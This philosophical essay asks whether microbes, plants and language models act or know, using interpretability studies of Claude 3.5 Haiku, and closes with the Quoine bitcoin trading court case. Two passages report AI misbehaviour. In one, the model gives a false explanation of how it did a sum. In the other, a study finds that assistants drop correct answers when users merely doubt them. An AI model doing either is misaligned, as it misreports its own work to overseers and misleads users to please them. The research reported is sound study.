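In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature, such as something to eat or somewhere to hide. Fulda thinks philosophers have assumed that agency requires cognition, and have therefore had to choose between treating bacteria as automata and crediting them with thought. In his view, bacteria are too adaptive to be automata, but they can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that people can.

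In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda recognises such a capacity by whether the creature would have done something else if its goal had required it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and right if the gazelle had gone right. An amoeba hunting a paramecium follows the same pattern through a quite different mechanism. Fulda also mentions *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled creature that has several ways of avoiding an irritant. In experiments published in 2019, it switched between them in a non-random order. An individual might bend away from the irritant and later contract or let go of its perch.

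The most demanding of the four accounts comes from Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*. They want to show that a whole organism can cause things without violating the laws of physics, and they propose eight criteria:

1. *Thermodynamic autonomy.* The system has a boundary and keeps itself out of equilibrium with what lies beyond it.
2. *Persistence.* It lasts long enough to have effects. Living things last by constantly renewing themselves, unlike rocks.
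3. *Endogenous activity.* Its activity comes partly from within, and doesn't just follow from stimuli.
4. *Holistic integration.* Its parts affect one another so much that no single part determines what it does.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy.* Its exact microscopic state doesn't fix what will happen next.
6. *Multiple realisability.* What it does depends on large-scale patterns, each of which many microscopic arrangements could produce.
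7. *Historicity.* Its history, through natural selection or learning, explains why it responds to signals as it does.
8. *Agent-level normativity.* Things are good or bad for the system as a whole, and not just for its parts.

Potter and Mitchell treat these criteria as matters of degree. *E. coli* does well on the fourth, because the same amount of sugar can produce different behaviour depending on the state of the cell's metabolism, so it is misleading to single out the pathway from receptor to motor as the cause of what the cell does. This also weakens Steward's reason for doubting that a paramecium settles anything, at least if she doubted it because so few factors seem to determine where such a creature goes. The fifth criterion doesn't help to separate agents from other things, because Potter and Mitchell base it on quantum physics, which applies equally to inanimate objects.

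The four accounts nearly agree about *E. coli* but disagree about other cases. Fulda finds agency in the repair of DNA inside a cell, which Burge would regard as the work of a subsystem. The neutrophil in Rogers's film behaves like a hunter, and Fulda compares it to one. Potter and Mitchell hold that in a many-celled animal things are good or bad for the whole animal, because natural selection no longer favours its cells individually. On their view, the neutrophil's chase should probably be attributed to the person whose blood it is in, although she doesn't know about it and can't stop it. A perfect copy of *E. coli* that formed by accident would sustain and regulate itself like any other, so Barandiaran and colleagues could call it an agent at once, while Potter and Mitchell would have to wait until it had a history.

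### A candle flame and a thermostat

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and burns, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. The matter in the flame constantly changes but the pattern remains, and the flame recovers its shape after a light puff of wind. So it has some of the persistence and inner activity that Potter and Mitchell require. But it has no other way to keep burning when the wax runs low. It fails Fulda's test because it persists without being flexible, and it fails Barandiaran's because it doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Burge's account concerns organisms, so the flame isn't a candidate.

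A thermostat regulates temperature well, but switching on the heating does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence, and its makers decided where the device begins and ends. Fulda says that a thermostat's goals are derivative, because its designers determine them, while an organism's goals are intrinsic. The thermostat also does badly on most of Potter and Mitchell's criteria.

A simple device can combine the two features. Suppose a thermostat is in a mountain hut where a hard frost would make its battery fail. By turning on the heater, it regulates its surroundings and keeps itself running. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that it doesn't produce its own parts, as a bacterium does, and so isn't an individual in the sense they need. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why a thing must make its own parts to act. The best answer is probably that a bacterium has to keep rebuilding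 itself or die, so some conditions are bad for it whatever anybody wants, whereas a dead battery is bad only for people who want a warm hut. Potter and Mitchell don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine with such needs might qualify as an agent on their account.

### Whether agency explains anything

In 2025 the biologist James DiFrisco and the philosopher Richard Gawne argued that biologists don't need the idea of agency. An organism may look as if it is pursuing a goal because natural selection favoured ancestors that behaved this way, or it may mentally represent a goal, as people do. DiFrisco and Gawne think there is no third kind of goal-directedness that yeast, ferns and mammals all share. A reliable tendency towards some end state doesn't make that state a goal, because animals reliably die and nobody thinks dying is their goal.

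They also doubt that anyone could test the claim that a whole organism causes its behaviour. An experimenter can change a cell's parts or its temperature, but she can't change the whole while leaving the parts alone. If the cell's metabolism affects how it responds to sugar, she should include metabolism in her account of the mechanism. They are similarly sceptical of talk of choice. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available, and one can call this a decision, but nobody calls it a decision when a heated layer of liquid switches between patterns of flow.

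DiFrisco and Gawne also criticise the idea that agency comes in degrees and that even the simplest living systems have some. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025), for example, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. They reply that flight also evolved gradually, but it doesn't help to say that the flightless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks they have misunderstood what sort of concept agency is. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he accepts that agency arises from ordinary mechanisms shaped by natural selection, but denies that this makes it unreal. Ice still melts even though we can explain melting by the motion of molecules overcoming the bonds between them. Biologists still need a word for photosynthesis even though it consists of chemical reactions. Natural selection also doesn't compete with agency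 as an explanation. Selection gave animals eyes, but explaining how they see requires optics. Similarly, selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not when a particular fox will give up.

Ball seems to be right that a thing can have a mechanism and a history and still be real. An example he takes from DiFrisco and Gawne also suggests an answer to the charge that attributions of agency can't be tested. A "phage" and a bacterium take the place of Heider and Simmel's shapes, and Ball says that the phage is pursuing the bacterium as much as a fox pursues a hare. But "phage" ordinarily means a virus that can't propel itself. It drifts until it bumps into a bacterium, so it isn't pursuing anything. Ball may have been thinking of a phagocyte, a cell that eats others, such as the neutrophil. A film of either might look like a chase, but only the neutrophil would change course if the bacterium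 did, which an experimenter could check by moving the bacterium.

A creature's behaviour may not be enough to show which goal it has. When one of Adler's bacteria swims towards a chemical it can't digest, it is making a mistake if its goal is food, but succeeding if its goal is to have more of its receptors occupied. To identify the goal, DiFrisco and Gawne would look to natural selection, and Barandiaran and colleagues to what keeps the creature alive.

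These standards usually agree, but DiFrisco and Gawne mention an animal for which they don't. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, and males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. The males that mate do badly by the standard of staying alive but very well by the standard of natural selection, which is the more plausible standard here. This supports DiFrisco and Gawne's account of goals, but it doesn't follow that the males, or bacteria, aren't doing anything. Even if biologists never need the word "agency" to explain how *E. coli* finds sugar, it can still be true that a living cell swims to the sugar while a dead cell in the same water only drifts.

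### What plants can learn

A Venus flytrap has a few stiff trigger hairs on each half of its trap. Bending one sends an electrical signal across the trap. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Böhm and colleagues bent the hairs a set number of times and found that the trap stays open after one signal but snaps shut if a second follows within about twenty seconds. The second signal also starts the production of a hormone. After more than three signals, the trap begins to activate genes for digestive enzymes, and each further signal increases the effect.

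Newspapers reported that the plant can count. In 2020 Hiraku Suda and colleagues, who made flytraps that glow when calcium rises inside their cells, showed how it might do so. A first touch raises the calcium level, which then slowly falls, and a second touch within about thirty seconds pushes it over a threshold. Roughly, if each touch adds an amount q that fades with a time constant τ, the trap closes when

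q + q·e^(−t/τ) ≥ θ

where t is the time between the touches and θ is the threshold. A leaky bucket that tips over when it is full enough would obey a similar rule. The plant needs a memory lasting half a minute, but nothing in it has to represent the number two. It isn't even counting touches, strictly speaking, because Jan Burri and colleagues found in 2020 that one slow push can make a hair send more than one signal and close the trap.

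Unlike a bucket, the flytrap can still be wrong. If a falling twig closes the trap, no further signals follow, and the trap reopens after a day or so without producing digestive juices. The mistake resembles that of the dog that backs away from a stranger in its owner's coat. The plant wastes energy, and its own response corrects the mistake. But the next twig will close the trap in the same way because the plant, like Dretske's scarlet gilia, inherited its response rather than learning it.

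In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported an experiment that tested whether a plant can learn. They used *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed, and dropped potted plants fifteen centimetres onto foam sixty times, a few seconds apart. Some plants began to keep their leaves open within the first few drops, and by the end the leaves were fully open. The leaves still folded when the researchers shook the plants instead, which suggested that the plants weren't just exhausted. Plants in dim light, which lose more by folding their leaves, stopped responding sooner. After repeated training, some plants still ignored the drop twenty-eight days later.

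Psychologists call it habituation when a creature stops responding to something harmless. If the mimosas habituated, each had changed because of its own history and in a way that suited its circumstances. A sieve or an ordinary thermostat can't do that, and Ryle and Dretske both thought such changes important. The psychologist Robert Biegler objected in 2018 that the tests hadn't properly excluded fatigue or a loss of sensitivity. Shaking may have been a stronger stimulus than dropping, and a tired plant might respond only to the stronger one. The effect after twenty-eight days is harder to explain as fatigue. Even so, one shouldn't say that the mimosa knows the drop is harmless, because all it does with whatever it has learned is stop responding.

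Gagliano's next experiment, published in 2016, could have shown much more. Her team grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and trained them for three days, in three two-hour sessions a day. In each session a fan blew down one arm, and then a blue light shone for an hour. The light came from the same arm as the fan for one group and from the opposite arm for the other. On the fourth day the team used the fan alone, placing it so that a seedling that had learned the connection would grow away from the arm where the light had last shone. In the two groups, 62% and 69% of the seedlings did so. Without the fan, every control seedling grew towards the arm where the light had last shone.

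The figures of 62% and 69% are not far from the 50% expected by chance, so they are impressive only if untrained control seedlings always grow towards the last light. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and whoever judged the results didn't know which treatment each plant had received. He found no evidence of learning, but his control seedlings also showed a much weaker tendency to grow towards the last light than Gagliano's had. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his set-up differed too much from theirs for the result to count as a failed replication. They may be right that his experiment doesn't refute theirs, since one can't train a plant with a light it hardly responds to. But one small experiment that another researcher could not reproduce is not enough reason to believe that peas can be conditioned.

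If other laboratories reproduced the result, it would matter a good deal for the question of knowledge. A breeze by itself means nothing to a pea. After training, a state set off by the breeze would control the plant's growth because of what that state had indicated during the plant's own life. Dretske required the same in his example of the bird and the monarch butterfly. When the fan blew on the fourth day and no light came, the seedling would be misrepresenting its surroundings, which on Dretske's theory would be very close to having a false belief. Evans would be less impressed, because the seedling, like his rat, could use its information in only one way.

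*E. coli* has a similar link between two signals, but no individual bacterium learns it. When an animal swallows the bacterium, the surroundings become warmer and then run short of oxygen, and warmth alone makes the cell start turning down the genes it uses to breathe. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported in 2008 that the link weakened when they reversed the usual connection between warmth and oxygen over many generations. Selection had changed the population, but each bacterium still had only the responses it inherited. For Dretske, it had therefore learned nothing, while Potter and Mitchell would count its ancestors' history in its favour.

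### Turning by growing

A shoot bends towards a window because the cells on its shaded side grow longer than those on the lit side. Charles Darwin and his son Francis found in 1880 that grass seedlings with covered tips didn't bend, although the bending happens lower down. A hormone, auxin, passes down from the tip and collects on the shaded side, where it makes the cells lengthen.

The sentence "The plant turned to the light" would be true even if the plant merely ended up facing that way. In fact the plant's own growth turns it, so the plant is both the agent and the patient of the change in Hyman's sense. The bending is also purposive in Frankfurt's sense, because if somebody rotates the pot, the shoot bends back towards the window, and the rotation alone doesn't explain this correction.

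Being slow and permanent doesn't stop growth from being an action, though some people will feel that it does. A woman who spends a year building a wall is acting all that time, and cutting down a tree is an action even though it can't be undone.

A better objection is that children grow too, and growing taller isn't something they do, even though it can be purposive. A child who has fallen behind through illness often grows unusually fast afterwards until she catches up. If her growth isn't an action, self-correction alone can't make the shoot's growth one. But catching up only restores the child's size, while the shoot's bending changes its relation to the light it feeds on. Barandiaran and colleagues require an organism to regulate its coupling with its surroundings, so their definition can include the shoot's bending and exclude the child's growth.

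The other accounts disagree. Burge says plants don't behave at all, although Pollon points out that biologists take a different view. Pollon's own account requires an organism to change its location, which rules out rooted plants even when they bend. This requirement seems arbitrary, because an adult barnacle stays in one place but still sweeps food out of the water with its legs. Fulda counts even an organism's development as a display of agency, but then he needs a way to exclude the child's growth.

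Frankfurt's puppet has a counterpart in plants. In the 1920s the Dutch botanist Frits Went cut the tips off oat seedlings and put a small block of jelly containing auxin on one side of each stump. The stumps bent away from the block in complete darkness. Their own cells did the growing, but Went decided which way they turned, as the boy with the strings decided where the spider's feet went. So a plant's turning can look exactly the same whether the plant or somebody else directs it.

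As with the clockwork spider, this contrast doesn't show that the plant acts. The case for the plant is stronger than for the toy because a shoot that bends the wrong way will starve, but it is weakened by how little of the plant takes part. A shoot bends in response to the light on its tip and the auxin below, much as a pupil widens in response to the dark. We can fairly say that the plant turns itself if the state of its roots or other branches makes a large enough difference to how the shoot bends; otherwise, a mechanism in the plant turns the shoot.

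## The language model: whether it knows what it says

A plant shoot can use what it registers about the light only to bend, whereas a language model can answer a question about a garden in Japan or about the hormone that bends the shoot. If a person had written the same answer, we would normally assume she knew it.

A language model is a neural network of the general type that Davies doubted could have tacit knowledge. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) A program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until there is a whole answer. In the first stage of training the network predicts the next word over and over in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting its connections to reduce the average of

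−ln p

where p is the probability the network gave to the word that really came next. If the next word is "Austin" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At 0.9 the penalty falls to about 0.11. In later stages developers reward the network for answers that people or other programs rate highly, or that pass a check, as the answer to a sum can.

Some people attribute language models' results to human-like capacities, and others to shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this dispute to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

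### Instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that models can know things, in a limited sense. In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, she proposed that knowledge is information used to guide action, and she classified knowers from the roundworm *C. elegans* upwards. The worm has only 302 neurons, but it can learn. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann let worms feed on a bacterium that made them ill, and afterwards the worms avoided its smell. A worm can't give reasons for avoiding the bacterium, but by Paul's definition it knows something about it, as Dretske's bird does about monarch butterflies.

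For language models, Paul uses an idea she and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim put forward in 2024. They credited models with "instrumental" knowledge, gained by using next-word prediction as an instrument, and contrasted it with people's "worldly" knowledge. The 2026 paper also describes instrumental versions of belief and justification, so the model has a counterpart for each part of the traditional account of knowledge.

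Paul's example is the Japanese garden Koraku-en. Suppose a traveller asks a model where Koraku-en is, and the model correctly answers that it is in Okayama. On the most natural reading, the model has an instrumental belief if some state inside it leads it to give this answer, and other answers consistent with it, when the task calls for them. The belief is instrumentally justified if it comes from a procedure that makes the model's predictions succeed, such as training on travel guides. Since the answer is also true, the model has instrumental knowledge of where the garden is, without needing to have seen it.

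Instrumental justification in this sense is weaker than the ordinary kind. A process reliabilist requires a process that mostly produces *true* beliefs, whereas the first stage of training rewards the model for predicting the word that came next, whether or not the text is true. If most travel guides put the garden in the wrong city, training would teach the model to put it there too. The two kinds of justification coincide only where people have mostly written the truth.

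The definition of knowledge also seems too broad. A thermostat uses information about the room to switch on the heating, so by this definition it apparently knows the room is cold. Paul could accept this, or she could deny that switching on the heating is an action. The second answer is more plausible, but then she has to show that a model acts when it produces a word.

### Whether the model is the instrument

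In *LLMs don't know anything*, their 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that a language model does anything at all. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. A language model likewise performs our tasks, not its own, and its answers preserve the truth only "by our lights".

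The comparison with a map doesn't show that tools can't know things. A customs officer uses a sniffer dog to find drugs. The dog is his instrument and the task is his, but the dog still knows which suitcase has the smell, at least in Sosa's sense of animal knowledge. The map doesn't know anything, but one obvious reason is that it does nothing with the information printed on it.

Goddu and colleagues also argue that a model of something never becomes the thing it models. This is true of a flight simulator, which does not fly. But a program that simulates an abacus produces correct sums. The two sides disagree partly about whether knowing is more like flying or more like adding.

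Their objection to the word "instrumental" is better. Psychologists use the word for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat presses a lever and gets food. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light appear in turn on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. The first stage of training is like watching the wall, because the next word in the text is the same whatever the network predicts. The objection is weaker against the later stages, where what the model writes affects what happens next.

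Another problem with Paul's phrase, that the model uses prediction as an instrument, is that it describes the engineers better than the model. People use an instrument for a purpose, as a woman uses a thermometer to decide whether she needs a coat. The engineers use prediction to get information into the network. But the trained network doesn't use prediction to find out where the garden is. If anything, it uses information about the garden to predict the next word. The model may still use information, and researchers can check this by looking inside it.

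### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly supplied "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or gone through two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

A single unit in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its purpose is hard to identify. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million features, a different kind of unit. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested the result by turning the same features up or down in the original model.

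The researchers found both routes. Some activity went more or less straight from Dallas to Austin, but features for Dallas also activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

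They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", though the sentence still mentioned Dallas. If it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. We can predict what the answer will change *to* only by treating the altered state as being about Texas, as with the speaker who learns that a name stands for Jack and not John.

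This evidence comes from one model and one sentence, although the same swap worked with some other places. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the sentences they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The substitute network also only approximates the model. The results show that a model can work this way, but they don't show how often it does.

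They make it harder to think of a model as a library. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) treats large models less as agents than as technologies, like writing and print, that give people access to what others have found out. That seems right about where the information comes from. But if a library has an atlas in one room and a list of state capitals in another, a reader has to combine the facts in them, whereas here the network combined the facts itself.

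### World models

Paul's contrast between instrumental and worldly knowledge relies on the premise that language models lack world models. A world model is an inner structure that represents things and how they relate, and that its owner can use for many tasks. For example, a woman who knows her town can walk to the station, direct a visitor there and find another way when a road is closed.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could tell from its inner states which pieces were on which squares, although it had never been given a picture or description of the board. When they altered those states, its predictions changed to match the altered board. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported that seven language models trained on the game had all learned the layout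 of the board.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with a disease. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question hadn't named, and suggested asking about her eyesight. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about her appetite, a reasonable question about the other illness represented in its features.

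Other results are less favourable. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when they adapted it to related problems in physics, it failed to apply Newton's mechanics and seemed to rely on a separate rule of thumb for each task.

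Paul's premise is therefore too strong. A network can have a working model of an Othello board, but it can also predict taxi routes very well without a proper map of the city. Accurate prediction doesn't show whether a network has such a model, so we have to test how it responds when something changes. If a language model represents Koraku-en as being in Okayama, its answers should also be correct about which castle stands across the river and whether someone staying in Tokyo could walk to the garden before lunch. Yildirim and Paul suggested in 2024 that models might recover worldly knowledge by degrees, which fits this evidence better than a sharp line between two kinds of knowledge.

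### Budding and the moved Eiffel Tower

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can meet Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge. Her argument doesn't depend on whether models act. The condition about meaning is easy to satisfy, since a model takes in words and puts out words. The words have their meanings only by human convention, as a calculator's digits do, but Davies's condition allows that.

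Davies thought that networks usually fail the condition about a shared physical property, because their pattern for coffee may change with the context. Budding replies that a modern language model first turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings be close together in this space, so that the network handles them similarly.

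This may not weaken Davies's condition much. The metal strip in a thermostat has a slightly different shape at 15 degrees than at 16, yet both shapes close the same switch. The shapes share the physical property of falling within a certain range.

The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are even closer to what Davies wanted. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three words for "small" have no letters in common, but of the 27 features the researchers identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English question, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The overlap was partial, since only ten of the 27 were among the important influences on the answer in all three languages.

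The remaining condition is that one mechanism is responsible for all the steps that fit a rule. For this, Budding relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's activity until it could no longer correctly finish sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the activity piece by piece until it gave the right answer again. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They then altered the connections there so that the model would say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. After such an edit, the model usually gave the new answer however they worded the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. A model that stored each sentence separately would have changed its answer to only one wording.

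Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Meng and colleagues used an early model, and their edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well. She concludes that the tracing may not find where a fact is stored. The finding may be more damaging than that, because an edit could give the model's answers a common cause that they didn't have before. If somebody at the exit of an office changed every letter that mentions the Eiffel Tower so that it said Rome, the letters would all agree, but it wouldn't follow that one person wrote them. The swap of Texas for California is less open to this objection, because it used features that the model already activates when the question is about Oakland.

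In her November 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding sets out criteria for experiments of this type and applies them to two methods. She finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one method identifies tacit knowledge.

If Budding is right, rules guide a model's answers and don't merely fit them. But a pocket calculator may also meet Davies's conditions without knowing any arithmetic, and Budding leaves open whether such states count as knowledge. Stich would ask whether the states combine freely with one another, and edited facts often don't. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that after researchers changed one fact in a model, it often failed to change its answers about other facts that followed from it. The editing method may be the cause, though, since a clumsy operation on one memory might leave a person with similar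 inconsistencies.

### A sum and its explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100, which allows a useful comparison with the pocket calculator. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses a memorised table of single digits, in which a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

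When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the sum again in this longer exchange and found the same features active as before, so the explanation was false.

In Quine's terms, the schoolbook rule fits the model's answer but doesn't guide it. The model explains a method it isn't using, unlike a cyclist who can balance but can't explain how. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, and learned to do them by a separate process.

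The false explanation doesn't show that the model fails to know the answer. People also invent reasons afterwards, as Kornblith pointed out. But the false explanation matters if knowledge requires reasons. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a model can say what follows from a thing's being red and what would count against it. Yet the model's answer isn't *based* on the reasons it gave, just as Ingrid's belief about the neighbourhood wasn't based on her evidence. A reliabilist won't object, because the method the model actually uses is a good one.

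Later models may have slightly more insight into themselves. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey reported that when he inserted a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activations, the model detected and correctly named it about a fifth of the time.

The adding features have a much wider range of uses than a calculator's sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so the year should be 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998. In another case, the model worked out (4 + 5) × 3 by using 9 as a step towards 27, without giving 9 as the answer.

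Evans said that the rat's state wasn't a belief because the rat could use it in only one way. The model's states do better on that test, because the model can use the same piece of arithmetic to date an article or fill in a table of costs, much as a reader can put the plot of *Bleak House* to different uses. But the reader's own wishes determine how she uses the plot, while the model's use of its arithmetic depends on what somebody has typed.

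### Collins on models and society

Collins's account of tacit knowledge gives him a different reason to doubt that models know much. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) observes that chatbots make things up as fluently as they state facts, and he attributes this to their lack of socialisation. A child grows up among people who care whether she tells the truth, and he argues that learning from the internet is no substitute. He allows that a machine might one day acquire something equivalent if it could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

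*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises his more recent work with Thorne. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small groups of experts, which models currently can't join. In their view, models often seem to improve because people have written down what they previously only said, so the intelligence belongs to the people. They also made up a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, and the models answered it very differently from a panel of humans. They expect models to catch up soon, again by drawing on what people write down.

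That prediction makes the theory difficult to refute. Collins can explain a model's failure by saying that the relevant discussion hasn't been written down yet, and its success by saying that somebody must have written it down. A fairer test would use problems that nobody had solved when the model's training ended. Even then, Collins could say that the methods came from people, but chemistry students also get their methods from other people and come to know some chemistry.

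*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* sets Budding against Collins and Thorne, and agrees with the latter two that collective tacit knowledge is held by communities. But the two positions are compatible. Budding asks whether a network contains mechanisms of a certain kind, and a network could contain many of them and still be unable to tell which of two physicists to trust. Collins's argument also does little to show that a model can't know where a garden is, because anyone can look that up without belonging to an expert community.

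### Whether a model answers to the truth

A more general objection is that truth is not the standard a model has to meet. If a guidebook wrongly says that the garden is in Kyoto, the first stage of training penalises the network for expecting "Okayama". So when we ask a model a question, we seem to be asking which words usually come next. In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that what ChatGPT produces is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

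One reply is that the two standards mostly coincide, since it is hard to predict accurate writing without keeping track of its subject. This reply doesn't cover cases where people commonly write something false. A better reply is that the later stages of training change what counts as success.

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When they gave it only the beginning of a sentence to continue, as in the first stage of training, it wrote "pickleball". When they asked it a question instead, it replied that it couldn't find any record of him. In the question format, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, which is why the model answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model assigned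 Batkin sports more or less at random, including chess. They had to intervene quite strongly, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Still, whether the model answers depends on a state that roughly indicates whether it has the information, whereas someone with no concern for the truth would have invented a sport for Batkin as readily as he named Jordan's.

This mechanism can go wrong. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, so the model had apparently recognised his name without having the fact it needed. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer.

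On Dretske's theory, we can call the Karpathy answer a misrepresentation. Training gave these features control over the answer because of what they indicated, much as getting sick rewired the bird. The error is therefore more nearly the model's own than the torn sieve's error is the sieve's. But the developers chose to reward declining over inventing an answer, and they could have rewarded the opposite. The sniffer dog's handler also chooses what to reward, but the dog wants the biscuit. When the model misplaces a garden, the traveller may catch the wrong train, but there is no comparable evidence that anything goes badly for the model.

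Knowledge may not require such a stake. A man who is wrong about the population of a country he will never visit has made a mistake of his own, although it does him no harm. A defender of the requirement can answer that the man's capacity to form beliefs serves his needs, even if this belief doesn't. That may be why we naturally treat an animal's errors as its own, but the traditional conditions for knowledge don't include having needs.

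The belief condition raises a difficulty that is easier to investigate. Someone who believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama won't usually give up the belief because a stranger looks doubtful. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the AI assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. Newer models may do this less, but when a model does abandon a correct answer, researchers can look at what changes inside it. If the internal state that represents the garden as in Okayama stays the same while the answer changes to Tokyo, the model arguably knows where the garden is and is telling the traveller something else. If that state changes too, it is much harder to argue that the model believed its first answer.

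## The trading program: whose knowledge counts in court

Judges sometimes have to decide who knew what because the outcome of a case depends on it, while philosophers can leave open whether a language model knows where a garden is. Two courts in Singapore had to decide this in a case about a sale that two computer programs made late one evening without anybody noticing.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

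Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of its market-making, which means placing orders so that other traders always have somebody to trade with. A program priced these orders using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost its connection to the other exchanges and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned Quoine was switched off.

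Over the next six days the old orders dwindled. Late on 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough to cover their loans, and it automatically began buying ether for them at the best price on offer. The cheap offers soon ran out, and the price rose from about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether to as much as 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 pm the best remaining offers were from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading company, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the normal rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the buyers had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

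*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judgment of the Singapore International Commercial Court, counts seven trades. In the appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal counts 13, while the dissenting judge, Lord Mance, counts seven. They agree on the amounts.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written nearly all of its trading program. The program calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have stopped running if there were too few. To prevent this, Boonen made it add its own "deep price" to the list. In June 2016 he set this at 10 bitcoin for one ether, a price at which he thought B2C2 wouldn't regret selling. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

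### What Boonen knew

Quoine's terms said that a completed order was irreversible, so Quoine relied mainly on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. If one party is mistaken about a fundamental term of a contract, such as the price, and the other party actually knows this, the contract is void. If the other party didn't know but ought to have known, a court in Singapore can still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

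An earlier Singapore case shows how this works when the buyers are people. A shop's employee accidentally changed the price of a printer on its websites from 3,854 dollars to 66, and by the next morning 784 people had ordered 4,086 of them. Some of the buyers sued when the shop refused to deliver, and they lost because they had known the price was a mistake. In Quoine's case, nobody knew about the sale until it was over.

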